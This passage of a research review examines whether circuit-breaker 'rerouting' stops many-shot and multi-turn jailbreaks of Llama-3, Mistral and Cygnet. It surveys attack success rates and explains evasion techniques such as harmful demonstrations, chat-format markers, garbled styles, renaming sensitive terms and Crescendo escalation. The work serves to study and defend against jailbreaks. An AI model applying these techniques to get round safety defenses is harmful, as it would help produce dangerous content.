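More informative tests would measure how a model's answers change as demonstrations accumulate. In the power law for many-shot jailbreaking, C sets the height of the curve and α sets its slope. The numbers below are invented and assume a floor of zero (K = 0) and a model that complies once the negative log-likelihood (NLL) of a harmful answer falls to 0.5.

| Invented case | C | α | Shots needed |
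|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 4 | 0.5 | 64 |
| Defense that doubles the height | 8 | 0.5 | 256 |
| Defense that halves the slope | 4 | 0.25 | 4,096 |

For the original model, C divided by 0.5 is 8, and raising 8 to the power 1/α, which is 2, gives 64. Halving α raises the power to 4, which gives 4,096. Ackerman and Panickssery estimate that 256 shots take about 32,000 tokens. At that rate, the three attacks would need roughly 8,000, 32,000 and 512,000 tokens.

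If rerouting removed only the mechanism that learns from harmful demonstrations, α would fall to zero and C would stay at 4. The harmful answer would then be as likely after one shot as it was in the original model, and no more likely after 1,000. A content check would make the harmful answer less likely at every number of shots, but each further demonstration would still raise its likelihood. A low attack success rate at, say, 64 shots fits both accounts, so distinguishing them requires measuring the harmful answer's likelihood across the full range of shots.

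RR also reduced compliance with plain harmful requests, which contain no demonstrations, so any loss of in-context learning cannot be its only effect.

The slope of a log-log plot can be misleading, though. Suppose a check cuts the probability of every harmful answer to 1% of what it would otherwise be. Since NLL is minus the logarithm of a probability, the check adds about 4.6 to the NLL at every number of shots, which raises the floor, K, without changing C or α. In the original model from the example, NLL falls from 4 at one shot to 0.5 at 64 shots. With the check, it falls from 8.6 to 5.1. The average steepness on a log-log plot drops from 0.5 to about 0.13, so anyone who fitted a straight line would think the model had almost stopped learning. Yet NLL falls by 3.5 in both cases, so the demonstrations still make the harmful answer about 33 times as likely.

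Anil and colleagues treat a lower slope and a higher floor as equally good solutions to many-shot jailbreaking. That is reasonable for security, since no number of shots can bring the NLL below the floor. But the two results support opposite conclusions about mechanism, so researchers should estimate the floor, K, separately or compare the drop in NLL itself.

Researchers often compute two numbers from the same data and take each to reflect a different part of a process. In signal-detection theory, for instance, they use a person's hits and false alarms to calculate how well the person can perceive a signal and how readily they report one. Sternberg warns that researchers have to test whether each number is a pure measure of its part. There is some evidence that the intercept and slope can vary separately. When Anil and colleagues changed the labels that mark the user's and assistant's turns,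 the intercept moved and the slope barely did. But the example above shows that a straight-line slope can mix learning with a check unrelated to learning.

A real check might also vary with the number of shots. Chen and colleagues explain many-shot jailbreaking by a drift in the model's representations as it processes harmful demonstrations. If that drift moved activations away from those the check relied on, the check could weaken as the prompt grew. A check that reacted to the demonstrations themselves could instead grow stronger, which would flatten the curve even if learning were intact. The curve's slope is better evidence than its height, but it wouldn't be conclusive alone.

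The same arithmetic shows how general damage could look selective. Suppose rerouting halved α for every kind of demonstration, and that a benign task started from C = 1 because the model already assigned fairly high probability to the right answers. The benign task would go from needing 4 shots to needing 16, which a researcher using 32 shots wouldn't notice. The harmful task would go from 64 shots to 4,096 and appear blocked. To rule this out, researchers need to measure the benign slope as well as benign accuracy, on a task the model can't already do.

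Ackerman and Panickssery used a suitable control, a parity task, when they tested a different defense. Each example is a string of 16 ones and zeros followed by the matching string of "odds" and "evens". The prompt contains no instructions, so a model has to work out the task from the examples, and accuracy improves with more examples, up to a point.

### Separating the lesson from the text

Most experiments compare harmful lessons in harmful text with harmless lessons in harmless text, so any difference in the results could come from the lesson or from the text. Experiments can separate the two by putting harmful lessons in harmless text and harmless lessons in harmful text.

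One test would use harmless text to teach an unwanted behavior. For example, a developer could tell a model to keep the word "marigold" secret, and an attacker could fill the prompt with examples of an assistant revealing it. If rerouting only detects harmful content, these examples would not trigger it, and the model should learn to reveal the word. If rerouting instead disabled a mechanism for learning to misbehave, the attack should fail.

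The opposite swap keeps the task legitimate and makes the text harmful. For example, a content moderator might give a model 50 abusive comments labeled "toxic" or "not toxic" and ask it to label another. A content check could disrupt this even though the answer is a harmless label. A model that had lost only the ability to learn harmful behavior should still be able to do the task.

| Test on a rerouted model | If rerouting disabled a separate harmful-learning mechanism | If rerouting added or strengthened a content check |
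|---|---|---|
| Harmful demonstrations, increasing in number | Harmful answers become no likelier | Harmful answers become likelier, from a lower starting point |
| Unwanted behavior in harmless text | Blocked | Learned |
| Legitimate task in harmful text | Learned | Disrupted |

Anil and colleagues used a partial version of this design, crossing benign and harmful questions with benign and harmful answers to make four kinds of demonstration. One kind paired innocent questions, such as whether the assistant knew anything about Cantonese opera, with abusive replies. Ackerman and Panickssery reused these insults. These demonstrations are a useful intermediate case because the replies are offensive but not dangerous, so a content check trained mainly on crime and weapons might miss them. They are not a clean swap, however, because a broader check could detect the abuse.

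The swaps work only if the supposed mechanisms divide demonstrations by the behavior they teach. A model could conceivably have one mechanism for learning from any text about violence or abuse and another for learning from everything else. The toxic-comment task would then fail even though the mechanisms were separate, and the marigold attack would succeed. Behavior alone would do little to distinguish these mechanisms from a content check, so researchers would have to examine the model's internals.

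### Why rerouting is an imperfect natural experiment

RR's training data make it a poor test of whether harmful and benign in-context learning use separate mechanisms. The training examples were harmful requests and answers, not demonstrations. None required the model to learn from its prompt, so the rerouting loss never acted on in-context learning itself. If RR does block harmful demonstrations, the simplest explanation is that they contain the kind of text it was trained to reroute.

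A failure would also be hard to interpret. If harmful demonstrations still worked, harmful and benign learning might share a mechanism, or the training text might have been too narrow. On Llama-3, RR protected best against the categories of harm covered by the training text. A prompt with 100 demonstrations differs from the short training samples in length and format, and perhaps in topic.

Good performance on benign tasks is partly a result of the training objective, because the retain loss penalizes any change to activations on harmless text. Finding that benign learning survived would therefore be weaker evidence for separate mechanisms than if the defense had not been trained to preserve it. It would still be some evidence, because the retain set consists largely of ordinary conversations, so preserving few-shot learning would require the effect to carry over to a different kind of prompt.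 Ackerman and Panickssery's defense has a similar limitation, since they included number-sequence tasks in training specifically to preserve in-context learning.

A more basic problem is that the training may create the separation it is supposed to test for. Davies explains that neuropsychologists assume subtractivity, meaning that brain damage can remove or impair parts of the mind but can't add new ones. Without this assumption, a patient's abilities might reveal more about the injured brain than about the normal one. RR may well violate it. Its loss rewards a model for changing its activations on harmful text and keeping them the same on harmless text, and the most direct way to do both is to detect harmful text and react to it. Training could add this detection to a model that lacked it. A dissociation in the rerouted model would then show what 150 steps of training had added, even if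 the original model had a single learning mechanism.

RR also changes about two-thirds of the model's layers, so a successful result wouldn't identify which components mattered. Teuber's original definition of double dissociation required damage at different sites, and RR's changes aren't that localized. *What Do Safety-Aligned LLMs Learn From Mixed Compliance Demonstrations?* cites earlier work that linked the influence of false or harmful demonstrations to "false induction heads", late-layer heads that copy misleading information from the prompt. If some of these heads are in the last third of the model, RR changes only the activations that reach them, not their weights.

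Finally, RR may interfere with reading before learning begins, because its loss applies to the user's text as well as the assistant's. Sternberg describes a similar confusion in sleep research. Researchers who compared tired people across many tasks concluded that sleepiness impairs all thinking. Experiments that separated the stages within a task found that it slowed the identification of what people saw but not the choice of a response. Because almost every task involves perception, this specific effect had looked like a general impairment. Every test of harmful demonstrations likewise involves reading harmful text. One way to check for this problem would be to end a prompt full of harmful demonstrations with an innocent question. If the rerouted model couldn't answer that either, the demonstrations would have disrupted its processing in general, and we could infer little about how it learns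 from its failure to follow them.

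## Does rerouting block harmful demonstrations?

A direct test would fill a rerouted model's prompt with harmful demonstrations and count how often the model complies with the next request. Nobody seems to have published this test, whether for the rerouted Llama-3 and Mistral models that Zou and colleagues released, for Cygnet or for a retrained copy. A paper on another subject may report a result, but the main studies of demonstration attacks don't. We therefore don't know whether rerouting stops a model from learning harmful behavior from examples, and the indirect evidence is mixed.

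### The missing test

People who study demonstration attacks have mostly tested defenses other than RR. Zheng, Pang and colleagues (2024) did not include it among the seven defenses they tested on Llama-2 in *Improved Few-Shot Jailbreaking Can Circumvent Aligned Language Models and Their Defenses*. Nor did Ma, Pan and Farahmand (2025), who tested five on Llama 3.1 8B in *PANDAS*, or Chen and colleagues (2026), who compared their own defense with five others.

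Convenience may be part of the reason. Most of the defenses they chose rewrite the prompt or filter text, so a researcher can add them to any model, whereas RR needs a training run for each one. But the run is short, and outsiders have done it. *AmpleGCG-Plus* (2024), a paper on attacks that use meaningless strings, rerouted Llama-2-7B-Chat with the public training scripts, and its attack then succeeded on only 10 of 520 requests. Zheng and colleagues used demonstrations to attack the same model without rerouting.

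Hughes, Price and colleagues (2024), in *Best-of-N Jailbreaking*, came closest to testing harmful demonstrations on rerouted models. They attacked rerouted Llama-3 and Cygnet, and they assembled a 100-shot prompt of harmful demonstrations, but they report results for that prompt only on Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

Researchers have already attacked the original versions of both models that Zou and colleagues rerouted, so half of the comparison exists. In *Jailbreak and Guard Aligned Language Models with Only Few In-Context Demonstrations*, Wei, Wang and colleagues (2023) got Mistral-7B-Instruct-v2 to comply with 69% of HarmBench requests. Zheng and colleagues reached more than 90% on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, using a different set of requests and some additional techniques. To complete the comparison, someone would only have to run the same prompts on the rerouted versions.

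### What demonstrations do to models without rerouting

Wei and colleagues showed that an attack can work with far fewer demonstrations than the hundreds used in many-shot jailbreaking. They tested GPT-4 on AdvBench, a set of about 500 harmful requests. The attack success rate was 0% with one demonstration, 1% with five, 46% with ten and 81% with twenty. On Llama-2-7B, it reached 58% with ten, the most that would fit in the prompt.

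Their explanation treats a language model as a mixture of two modes, one that gives harmful answers and one that gives safe answers. Before any demonstrations, the harmful mode has a small weight, λ. Each harmful demonstration is more probable under the harmful mode than under the safe one, so it shifts weight toward the harmful mode. If each is r times as probable, the odds of the harmful mode after k demonstrations are:

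odds(k) = λ/(1 − λ) × r^k

Suppose λ is 0.001 and r is 3. After five demonstrations the odds are about 0.24, which gives the harmful mode a 20% share. After ten, the odds are about 59 and the share is 98%. If a defense makes λ a hundred times smaller, the attacker needs only four or five more demonstrations to restore the original odds, since 3 to the power 4.2 is about 100.

Rerouting could work in two ways. It might only lower λ, in which case a few extra demonstrations would defeat it. Or it might spoil the model's answers in the harmful mode. Demonstrations would then still push the model into that mode, but it would write gibberish there, and adding more demonstrations would not help the attacker. The garbled text that rerouted models produce under attack fits the second possibility better. In either case, the model would still learn from harmful demonstrations as it did before rerouting.

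The mixture is a simplification because Wei and colleagues assume that earlier conversation doesn't change what either mode would answer. In their account, demonstrations can select a mode but can't change how it answers, even its writing style.

The next table gives success rates, in percent, for plain harmful demonstrations on AdvBench requests. The Llama-2 row comes from Zheng and colleagues and the others from Ma and colleagues. Both teams used versions of Llama Guard, Meta's safety classifier, as the judge. A dash means no result.

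| Model | 0 shots | 8 | 16 | 32 | 64 | 128 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | – | 0 | 0 | 0 | 92 | – |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.6 | 3.1 | 16.2 | 31.9 | 45.0 | 41.9 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.4 | 3.1 | 7.1 | 8.9 | 10.6 | 11.0 |
| GLM-4 9B | 1.4 | 34.2 | 34.0 | 32.1 | 36.2 | 32.9 |
| OpenChat 3.6 8B | 25.2 | 43.7 | 45.4 | 48.1 | 50.8 | – |

These curves are much less regular than the power laws that Anil and colleagues found for the likelihood of harmful answers. GLM-4's curve did not rise after eight shots, and Llama 3.1's was slightly lower at 128 shots than at 64. Ma and colleagues suggest that small models may not make good use of very long prompts, or that developers may have trained the newer ones against attacks of a particular length. Either way, a flat curve for a rerouted model would be little evidence that rerouting blocks harmful demonstrations unless the original model's curve rose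 over the same range.

The jump on Llama-2 from 0% to 92% is suspiciously large for one doubling of the number of demonstrations. Zheng and colleagues had shortened the demonstrations to about 64 tokens each, so 64 of them would roughly fill the model's 4,096-token context window. Problems caused by filling the window, such as losing the safety instructions at the start of the prompt, might explain some of the jump.

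Both teams also found ways to make each demonstration more effective. Ma and colleagues added praise for earlier answers, staged refusals that the user then corrects, and a choice of topics tuned to the request. With these changes, 64 demonstrations succeeded on 74% of requests to Llama 3.1 8B. Ma and colleagues also measured attention, the weight a model gives to each earlier part of the prompt. Both the praise and the corrections increased the model's attention to earlier demonstrations as it processed later ones. This is consistent with learning from the demonstrations, although attention scores alone can't show what a model learned.

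Zheng and colleagues inserted the formatting markers that separate a user's turn from the assistant's, and searched for the combinations of demonstrations that worked best. Eight short demonstrations had a success rate of 0% on Llama-2 without the markers and 88% with them. Markers from another model's format didn't work. *Self-Instruct Few-Shot Jailbreaking* (2025) suggests that the markers probably work because safety training never covered conversations with such an odd structure. An attack like this would be a hard test of rerouting as a defense. Plain demonstrations are better for studying how models learn, because success with the markers may be due as much to the strange format as to the examples.

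### Is prefilling like one demonstration?

RR resists prefilling, in which the attacker writes the opening of the answer. This seems a little like resisting a single demonstration, since in both cases the model reads text in which the assistant complies and then continues from it.

But a prefilled opening only weakly resembles a demonstration. The opening is already part of the answer the attacker wants, so the model only has to continue it, whereas a demonstration is a complete answer to some other request, and the model has to carry the pattern of compliance over to a new one. Results on ordinary models suggest that this difference matters. One prefilled opening was usually enough to make ordinary Llama-3 comply, while 32 complete demonstrations did not make Llama-2 comply. These are different models, but the gap is too large for prefilling to be a good substitute for a demonstration.

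Prefilling also closely resembles RR's harmful training text, which for Llama-3 consisted of answers without the requests. A prompt of dozens of finished exchanges and a new request resembles it much less. The demonstrations also build up evidence for compliance in a way that a single prefilled opening can't, which fits the gradual drift in activations that Chen and colleagues measured.

The prefilling result suggests that if harmful demonstrations led a rerouted model to start a harmful answer in plain prose, the model would probably break down before finishing. It doesn't show whether the demonstrations would make the model start. Rerouting also may not handle every prompt that contains earlier compliance, since *A Representation Engineering Perspective on the Effectiveness of Multi-Turn Jailbreaks* (2025) reports a 54.2% success rate on rerouted Llama-3 for an attack that escalates over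 several turns.

### Harmless examples as a way around rerouting

An attacker might not need harmful demonstrations. In the Best-of-N attack, Hughes and colleagues sent a model up to 10,000 versions of the same request, with random capital letters, scrambled words and altered characters, until one worked. The attack succeeded on 52% of requests to rerouted Llama-3, compared with 94% for Llama 3.1 8B.

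Adding two harmless example replies in the same garbled style, and written instructions to copy that style, raised the attack's success rate on Cygnet from 5% to 67% over up to 6,000 tries. A figure caption gives 86%, but 67% is probably right because it appears in three places in the text.

One explanation is that the model learned the style from the examples and then wrote harmful content in it. Garbled text may produce activations unlike those of the plain harmful text in the circuit breaker set, in which case rerouting would affect them less. *AmpleGCG-Plus* similarly proposes that its few successes came from unfamiliar strings leading to activations that the training never covered.

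If this is what happened, benign in-context learning can bypass the defense. The model already had the harmful knowledge from its original training, and the examples only taught it a style that hid the harmful content. Rerouting could then remove all learning from harmful demonstrations, whatever the mechanism, and still leave the model open to this attack. To prevent it, a developer would have to either restrict what the model learns from harmless examples or recognize harmful content in any style a model can pick up.

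Zheng and colleagues found something similar with a content check outside the model. They used Llama Guard to screen Llama-2's answers and replace unsafe ones with a refusal. They then altered their harmful demonstrations to teach the model to comply in a form that would also mislead the classifier, and eight of them succeeded on 96% of requests.

The Cygnet result is weaker evidence for this explanation than the jump to 67% suggests. About 90% of the responses that the judge marked as harmful contained Cygnet's notice that it had been short-circuited, so in most cases the defense triggered, but only after the model had produced something useful. The garbled style may have delayed the defense more often than it prevented it from triggering. Hughes and colleagues counted partial answers as successes, which is sensible for measuring security but doesn't separate these two effects.

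It is also unclear how much the examples contributed, because they came in the same system prompt as the written instructions and nobody tested the two separately. The model didn't always copy the style when it gave a harmful answer, and it refused requests more often, including harmless ones. Cygnet has other defenses that Gray Swan hasn't disclosed, and Hughes and colleagues chose the style partly hoping it would evade any text classifiers among them. A cleaner experiment would compare examples alone with instructions alone on rerouted Llama-3, with the same number of tries for each.

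In the same paper, requests that were hard to jailbreak on one ordinary model were usually hard on others, with rank correlations of about 0.6 to 0.8. The correlations between rerouted Llama-3 and the other models were only 0.3 to 0.5. If rerouting had made every request harder by a similar amount, the order should have stayed much the same. Rerouting seems to protect some requests far better than others, as a content check would if it detected some topics more reliably than others.

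### How many demonstrations fit?

A context window is the amount of text a model can take in at once, so it limits how many demonstrations a test can include. Llama-3-8B has a window of 8,192 tokens, and version 2 of Mistral-7B-Instruct has one of 32,768. Rerouting doesn't change the window, so the rerouted versions should accept equally long prompts, although the harmful text they trained on was short. Gray Swan listed a window of 16,000 tokens for the main version of Cygnet.

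The number of demonstrations that fit in a context window depends on their length. Zheng and colleagues used demonstrations of about 64 tokens. Ackerman and Panickssery's estimate implies about 125 tokens each, and Wei and colleagues fitted 15 into 4,096 tokens, or about 270 each. The table shows the most that each window could hold if no room were left for the request and the answer.

| Model | 64 tokens each | 125 tokens each | 270 tokens each |
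|---|---|---|---|
| Rerouted Llama-3-8B | 128 | 65 | 30 |
| Cygnet | 250 | 128 | 59 |
| Rerouted Mistral-7B | 512 | 262 | 121 |

Rerouted Llama-3 therefore can't fit in its context window the hundreds of ordinary demonstrations at which many-shot jailbreaking was strongest on Claude 2.0. Rerouted Mistral can, if the demonstrations aren't too long. But the limit doesn't justify leaving Llama-3 untested, since plain demonstrations were most effective against Llama 3.1 8B at 64 shots, and about that many would fit.

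A short context window leaves some doubt about what would happen with more shots. Ackerman and Panickssery had this problem when they tested a different defense on Llama 3.1 8B with at most 8,192 tokens. They describe that as the model's window, but Ma and colleagues give it as 128,000 tokens, so the limit probably came from Ackerman and Panickssery's setup. They concede that the effect of each extra demonstration might change beyond the range they could test, but think this is unlikely because Anil and colleagues saw no such change on larger models with hundreds of shots.

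A useful test could run the same prompts on the original and rerouted models, doubling the number of demonstrations from 1 to 64. It should count refusals and gibberish separately, because a refusal would suggest that the demonstrations never got the model to comply, whereas gibberish might mean that they did and that rerouting then disrupted the answer.

Rerouting could distort measurements of how likely a model is to give a harmful answer. To score a long answer, researchers feed it to the model token by token, and the harmful text could trigger the rerouting partway through. The model would then assign low probability to the later tokens, however much it had learned from the demonstrations. Scoring only the first few tokens would reduce this distortion.

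Demonstrations built from yes-or-no questions would mostly avoid rerouting, because one-word answers contain no harmful text to trigger it. Anil and colleagues used such questions to make models adopt malevolent personality traits. Many more of these short examples would also fit in the context window. If a rerouted model still picked up the traits but resisted demonstrations of dangerous instructions, that would suggest that rerouting responds to harmful content.

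## Does rerouting hold over long and multi-turn conversations?

Rerouting protects a model much less over a conversation than against a single prompt. Human attackers got harmful answers from rerouted Llama-3 on about half of the requests they tried, and in most later tests automated multi-turn attacks did about as well or better. These attacks don't fill the prompt with harmful demonstrations, so they don't directly test whether a rerouted model still learns from such demonstrations. Their success does suggest that a harmless-looking lead-up to a harmful answer can keep rerouting from triggering.

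### Human attackers

*LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet* (Li, Han et al., 2024) tested four defended versions of Llama-3-8B, including a rerouted model and Cygnet, against professional red teamers, who attack AI systems to find their weaknesses. The red teamers worked through a chat interface, so they couldn't see the models' internals or write the opening of an answer. Up to three people tried to elicit each of 240 HarmBench behaviors, with up to 30 minutes per person. An attack counted as successful only if at least one human reviewer and then GPT-4o agreed that it had worked.

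The red teamers succeeded on 51.7% of the behaviors with the rerouted model, and a successful attack took 13.9 minutes on average. Li and colleagues also ran six automated single-prompt attacks. The best, PAIR, succeeded on 5.4% of behaviors, and at least one of the six worked on 8.3%. RR still resisted the red teamers better than the other three defenses did. The red teamers succeeded against Cygnet 70.4% of the time, although every attack that used ordinary text had failed against it in the original tests. The 70.4% counts only answers that came before Cygnet's circuit breaker triggered. Including later answers, which API users could still get, raises it to 77.5%.

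Li and colleagues warn against comparing the human and automated success rates one-to-one. The red teamers could send as many messages as they liked in their half hour and adjust how random the model's answers were, while two of the automated attacks used the model's internals. The number of attempts alone can make a large difference. If each attempt had a 5% chance of success, at least one of 14 independent attempts would succeed 51% of the time. Hughes and colleagues got a similar success rate on rerouted Llama-3 without a conversation, by trying many altered versions of each request.

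The study also has no baseline, because the red teamers didn't attack an ordinary Llama-3-8B. Rerouting cut their success by more than two-fifths if they would have succeeded on 90% of behaviors without it, but made little difference if they would have succeeded on 60%.

The study also doesn't isolate the effect of having several turns. About 92% of the successful conversations across all four defenses took more than one turn, but the red teamers also used tricks that work in a single prompt, such as disguising words and inventing fictional settings.

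In a survey, several red teamers said that particular terms seemed to set off the rerouted model's gibberish. They got around this by renaming a sensitive thing, defining it without the usual word, and using the new name from then on. One complained that an innocent question about medicine could end in gibberish once the answer mentioned disease. These impressions fit a content check that depends heavily on vocabulary, though the model also rejected the euphemism about putting a boss to sleep forever, which suggests that it doesn't react only to obvious words.

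The renaming trick also relies on in-context learning, since the model must learn a new word's meaning from the conversation and use it in a later answer. Like the garbled style that helped attackers get past Cygnet, the new word is harmless in itself but may hide harmful content from the defense.

Red teamers also found that one gibberish answer spoiled the rest of the conversation, so they had to go back or start again. If harmful text early in a conversation can disrupt everything after it, a prompt full of harmful demonstrations might make a rerouted model break down regardless of what it had learned from them. But the model may have been continuing its own gibberish, since language models tend to continue any pattern in their prompt. Fluent demonstrations wouldn't give it any gibberish to continue.

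### Crescendo

An automated attack with a fixed method is a cleaner test than human attackers who mix tactics. Crescendo starts with harmless questions and moves gradually toward a harmful goal, often by asking the model to expand on its last answer, so no single message has to look dangerous. A conversation might begin with the history of a war, turn to the weapons soldiers improvised, and end with how they made them.

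In *A Representation Engineering Perspective on the Effectiveness of Multi-Turn Jailbreaks*, Bullwinkel, Russinovich and colleagues (2025) ran Crescendo against ordinary Llama-3-8B and the rerouted version that Zou and colleagues released. They ran 20 attacks against each model for each of ten harmful objectives. One language model wrote the attacker's messages and another judged the answers. The attacker had up to ten turns and could withdraw a refused message and try another up to ten times. The table gives the success rates in percent.

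| Objective | Ordinary Llama-3-8B | Rerouted Llama-3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Molotov cocktail manual | 55.6 | 7.1 |
| Blog post promoting self-harm | 68.8 | 38.5 |
| Methamphetamine recipe | 23.5 | 23.1 |
| Phishing email | 83.3 | 75.0 |
| Illegal firearm conversion | 52.9 | 62.5 |
| Engineering a pathogen | 66.7 | 62.5 |
| Story promoting child abuse | 100 | 94.4 |
| Propaganda inciting violence | 76.5 | 72.2 |
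| Untraceable murder | 37.5 | 23.1 |
| Credit card fraud | 72.2 | 56.2 |
| Overall | 64.2 | 54.2 |

Rerouting reduced the overall rate by only about a sixth, compared with nine-tenths in Zou and colleagues' single-prompt tests. Nearly two-thirds of the net reduction across the ten objectives came from the Molotov cocktail manual and the self-harm post. The rate for methamphetamine hardly changed, and the rate for the firearm conversion rose. This unevenness fits the earlier finding that RR protects some topics much better than others on Llama-3.

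The samples are too small to support firm conclusions about single objectives, though. Several of the rates, such as 7.1%, are impossible with 20 runs, so the team apparently scored fewer (one success in 14 would give that rate). Even with all 200 runs per model, chance could occasionally produce a ten-point gap in the overall rate. The automated judge was also unreliable, since Bullwinkel and colleagues found that its verdicts didn't always match their definition of a successful attack.

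### Other multi-turn attacks

More recent studies also found that rerouting helps less in conversation, but they disagree about how much less. In *NEXUS*, Rafiei Asl, Narula and colleagues (2025) tested three attacks on ordinary and rerouted models. One was ActorAttack, which approaches the harmful goal through people and things connected with it. Another was their own attack, NEXUS, which maps out related topics, tries out conversations about them on a model and drops the unpromising ones. In *D-Judge*, Gong, Wei and colleagues (2026) used five multi-turn attacks to compare circuit breakers with their own defense, which rewrites a model's answers to mislead the attacker.

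| Study | Attack | Model | Ordinary (%) | Rerouted (%) | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bullwinkel and colleagues | Crescendo | Llama-3-8B | 64.2 | 54.2 | 16% |
| Rafiei Asl and colleagues | Crescendo | Llama-3-8B | 60.0 | 47.5 | 21% |
| Rafiei Asl and colleagues | ActorAttack | Llama-3-8B | 79.0 | 55.2 | 30% |
| Rafiei Asl and colleagues | NEXUS | Llama-3-8B | 98.4 | 68.5 | 30% |
| Rafiei Asl and colleagues | Crescendo | Mistral-7B | 62.0 | 51.1 | 18% |
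| Rafiei Asl and colleagues | ActorAttack | Mistral-7B | 85.5 | 57.8 | 32% |
| Rafiei Asl and colleagues | NEXUS | Mistral-7B | 99.4 | 64.3 | 35% |
| Gong and colleagues | Average of five | Llama-3-8B | 45.6 | 17.0 | 63% |

The two Crescendo results on Llama-3 are close, which makes it less likely that the small reduction Bullwinkel and colleagues found was a fluke. The results for Llama-3 and Mistral are also similar. Rerouted Mistral was more than twice as vulnerable as rerouted Llama-3 to single prompts, so Llama-3's advantage mostly disappears in multi-turn conversations.

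Gong and colleagues' 17.0% is much better for rerouting than the other results. Their attacks were also less successful against the ordinary model, so they may have been weaker. Or gibberish may stop some attacks more completely than others. An attack that can withdraw its last message can recover from a gibberish answer, while one that has to continue the conversation may fail, as the human red teamers found.

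Absolute attack success rates are hard to compare across studies. *X-Boundary* (Lu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) found that Crescendo succeeded 34% of the time on ordinary Llama-3-8B, compared with 60.0% and 64.2% in the table. Differences in attack budgets and judges could account for this. *MT-JailBench* (Zhang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) tested five multi-turn attacks under the same limits on turns, retries and strategies, and some lost much of their advantage. Changing the judge also changed the success rates substantially.

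*SEMA-Auto* (2026) adds that counting a conversation as a success if any turn works gives one attack several chances. Researchers can make the comparison fair by giving a single-prompt attacker the same number of attempts, or by scoring only the final turn so that both kinds of attack get one attempt. Comparing an ordinary and a rerouted model within one study avoids much of this problem, because both face the same attack and the same judge. The last column of the table is therefore more informative than the rates themselves.

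### Why the same answer can look harmless

To investigate how Crescendo gets past rerouting, Bullwinkel and colleagues studied five successful conversations, which they carried out by hand so that they could check the answers themselves. They then fed the model each conversation's final answer, unchanged, after different amounts of the conversation, from the last question alone to the full history. Any change in the answer's activations therefore had to come from the text before it.

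The team trained a probe, a small neural network, to tell from the activations whether each token came from RR's circuit breaker set or its retain set. They used the answers from 2,400 exchanges in each set. On held-out tokens, the probe was right 99.9% of the time for the rerouted model and 99.7% for the original. They seem to have split the data by token rather than by answer, so the probe may have trained on other parts of the answers it was tested on, which would inflate its accuracy.

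For the rerouted model, the probe read layer 20, one of the two layers where the rerouting loss was applied. High accuracy there is expected if the training worked, and it makes the probe a rough test of whether rerouting has taken effect on a given token.

In both models, the probe classified fewer tokens of the final answer as harmful when the team restored more of the conversation. The largest drop usually came when they added just one earlier exchange. The firearm conversation was an exception, and they suggest that it may differ too much from the harmful text in the circuit breaker set. With the whole conversation restored, the activations of the answers were closer to those of harmless text than harmful text.

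Three variations helped to show which parts of the history mattered:

- **One message:** When the team put the whole history into a single user message, the probe's readings were almost the same. The rerouted model also still complied in four of the five cases.
- **Earlier answers masked:** When they prevented the final answer from drawing on the model's earlier answers, the probe classified more of it as harmful in some conversations, including the one about methamphetamine. In others the effect was much smaller.
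- **Direct request:** When they replaced the history with a plain statement of the harmful goal, the share classified as harmful rose considerably every time.

The rerouted model therefore represents the same words as harmful after an explicit request and as mostly harmless after a gradual approach. This counts against Zou and colleagues' assumption that the activations behind a harmful answer don't depend on how the attacker asked. If the activations depend on the conversation, an attacker can get the same answer without producing the activations that RR learned to reroute. The model then writes the answer much as it would have before the training, because RR never removed its ability to do so.

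This explanation fits the evidence well, but the evidence comes from only five conversations, one attack method and two versions of one model. The team also chose only successful attacks, in which rerouting had failed to stop the answer. Probing failed attacks too would show whether the activations differ when rerouting works.

Bullwinkel and colleagues acknowledge that they can't be sure what the probe measures. It was trained on single exchanges, so a long history might change its readings for reasons unrelated to harm. The test with the direct request can't rule this out, because that prompt was shorter as well as more explicit. A better control would put the direct request after several turns of harmless conversation on another subject. If the probe still classified the answer as harmful, the gradual approach, rather than the extra text, would be responsible for the change in readings.

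By contrast, in *The Geometry of Harmfulness in Multi-Turn Attacks*, Husieva and Alvarez (2026) found that harmful and harmless conversations became easier to tell apart over successive turns in three ordinary models. However, they measured activations on the user's messages, not on the answer, so a model might represent a conversation as harmful while representing its own answer as harmless.

### Length, turns and demonstrations

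Prompt length, the number of turns and the presence of harmful demonstrations can vary separately. Researchers still often discuss many-shot and multi-turn attacks together, because both put a lot of text before the final request.

| Attack | Very long prompt | Several real turns | Harmful demonstrations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Many-shot jailbreaking | Yes | No, one query made to look like many turns | Yes |
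| Crescendo | No | Yes | No |
| Crescendo history in one message | No | No | No |
| Harmful request in a long, harmless text | Yes | No | No |

Crescendo seems to succeed because the earlier text makes the final answer look like part of a harmless discussion, not because of the number of turns or great length. In Bullwinkel and colleagues' variations, putting everything in one message made almost no difference, and a single earlier exchange usually had the largest effect.

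Crescendo can overlap with demonstrations, because late in a conversation the model may already have given answers that are close to harmful, and these could act like demonstrations of compliance. If that were the main reason the attack worked, hiding the earlier answers should have had a large effect in every conversation. It had a large effect in only some of them, so the model learning from its own compliance may help explain those cases but probably isn't the general explanation.

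Crescendo mainly tests how much harmful content rerouting can detect. When Lu and colleagues added multi-turn attacks to the circuit breaker set, Crescendo's success rate on Llama-3-8B fell from 34% to 10%, though the model also refused more harmless requests. The weakness seems to come at least partly from gaps in the original training text. These failures are weak evidence about whether harmful and benign in-context learning use separate mechanisms, because Crescendo doesn't depend on the model learning from harmful examples.

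Rerouted models would not necessarily fail against many-shot jailbreaking. A prompt full of harmful demonstrations is openly harmful, and Bullwinkel and colleagues found that an openly harmful request made the model represent the answer as more harmful. Rerouting might therefore trigger more reliably than it does against Crescendo. But Chen and colleagues measured a drift toward benign activations in ordinary models. If that drift carried over to the answer in a rerouted model, enough demonstrations might keep rerouting from triggering. Either result could occur in a model that learns from harmful and benign demonstrations in the same way.

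### Long documents and padded prompts

Nobody seems to have published a test of a rerouted model on long documents or on prompts padded with harmless text. Such prompts would contain no demonstrations or gradual escalation, so the test would show whether length alone weakens rerouting.

Long contexts weaken ordinary refusals. *Jailbreaking in the Haystack* (2025) reports that models refuse far fewer harmful requests as a harmless context grows, and that their refusals decline much faster than their general abilities. Its attack puts a harmful goal inside a long, harmless text on a related subject.

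Rerouting could be a useful backup to refusal here. If a long document stopped the model from refusing a plainly worded request, the model would begin a plainly harmful answer, the kind of text RR trained it to disrupt. But if the document changed how the model represented the answer, as a Crescendo history seems to, rerouting would fail along with refusal.

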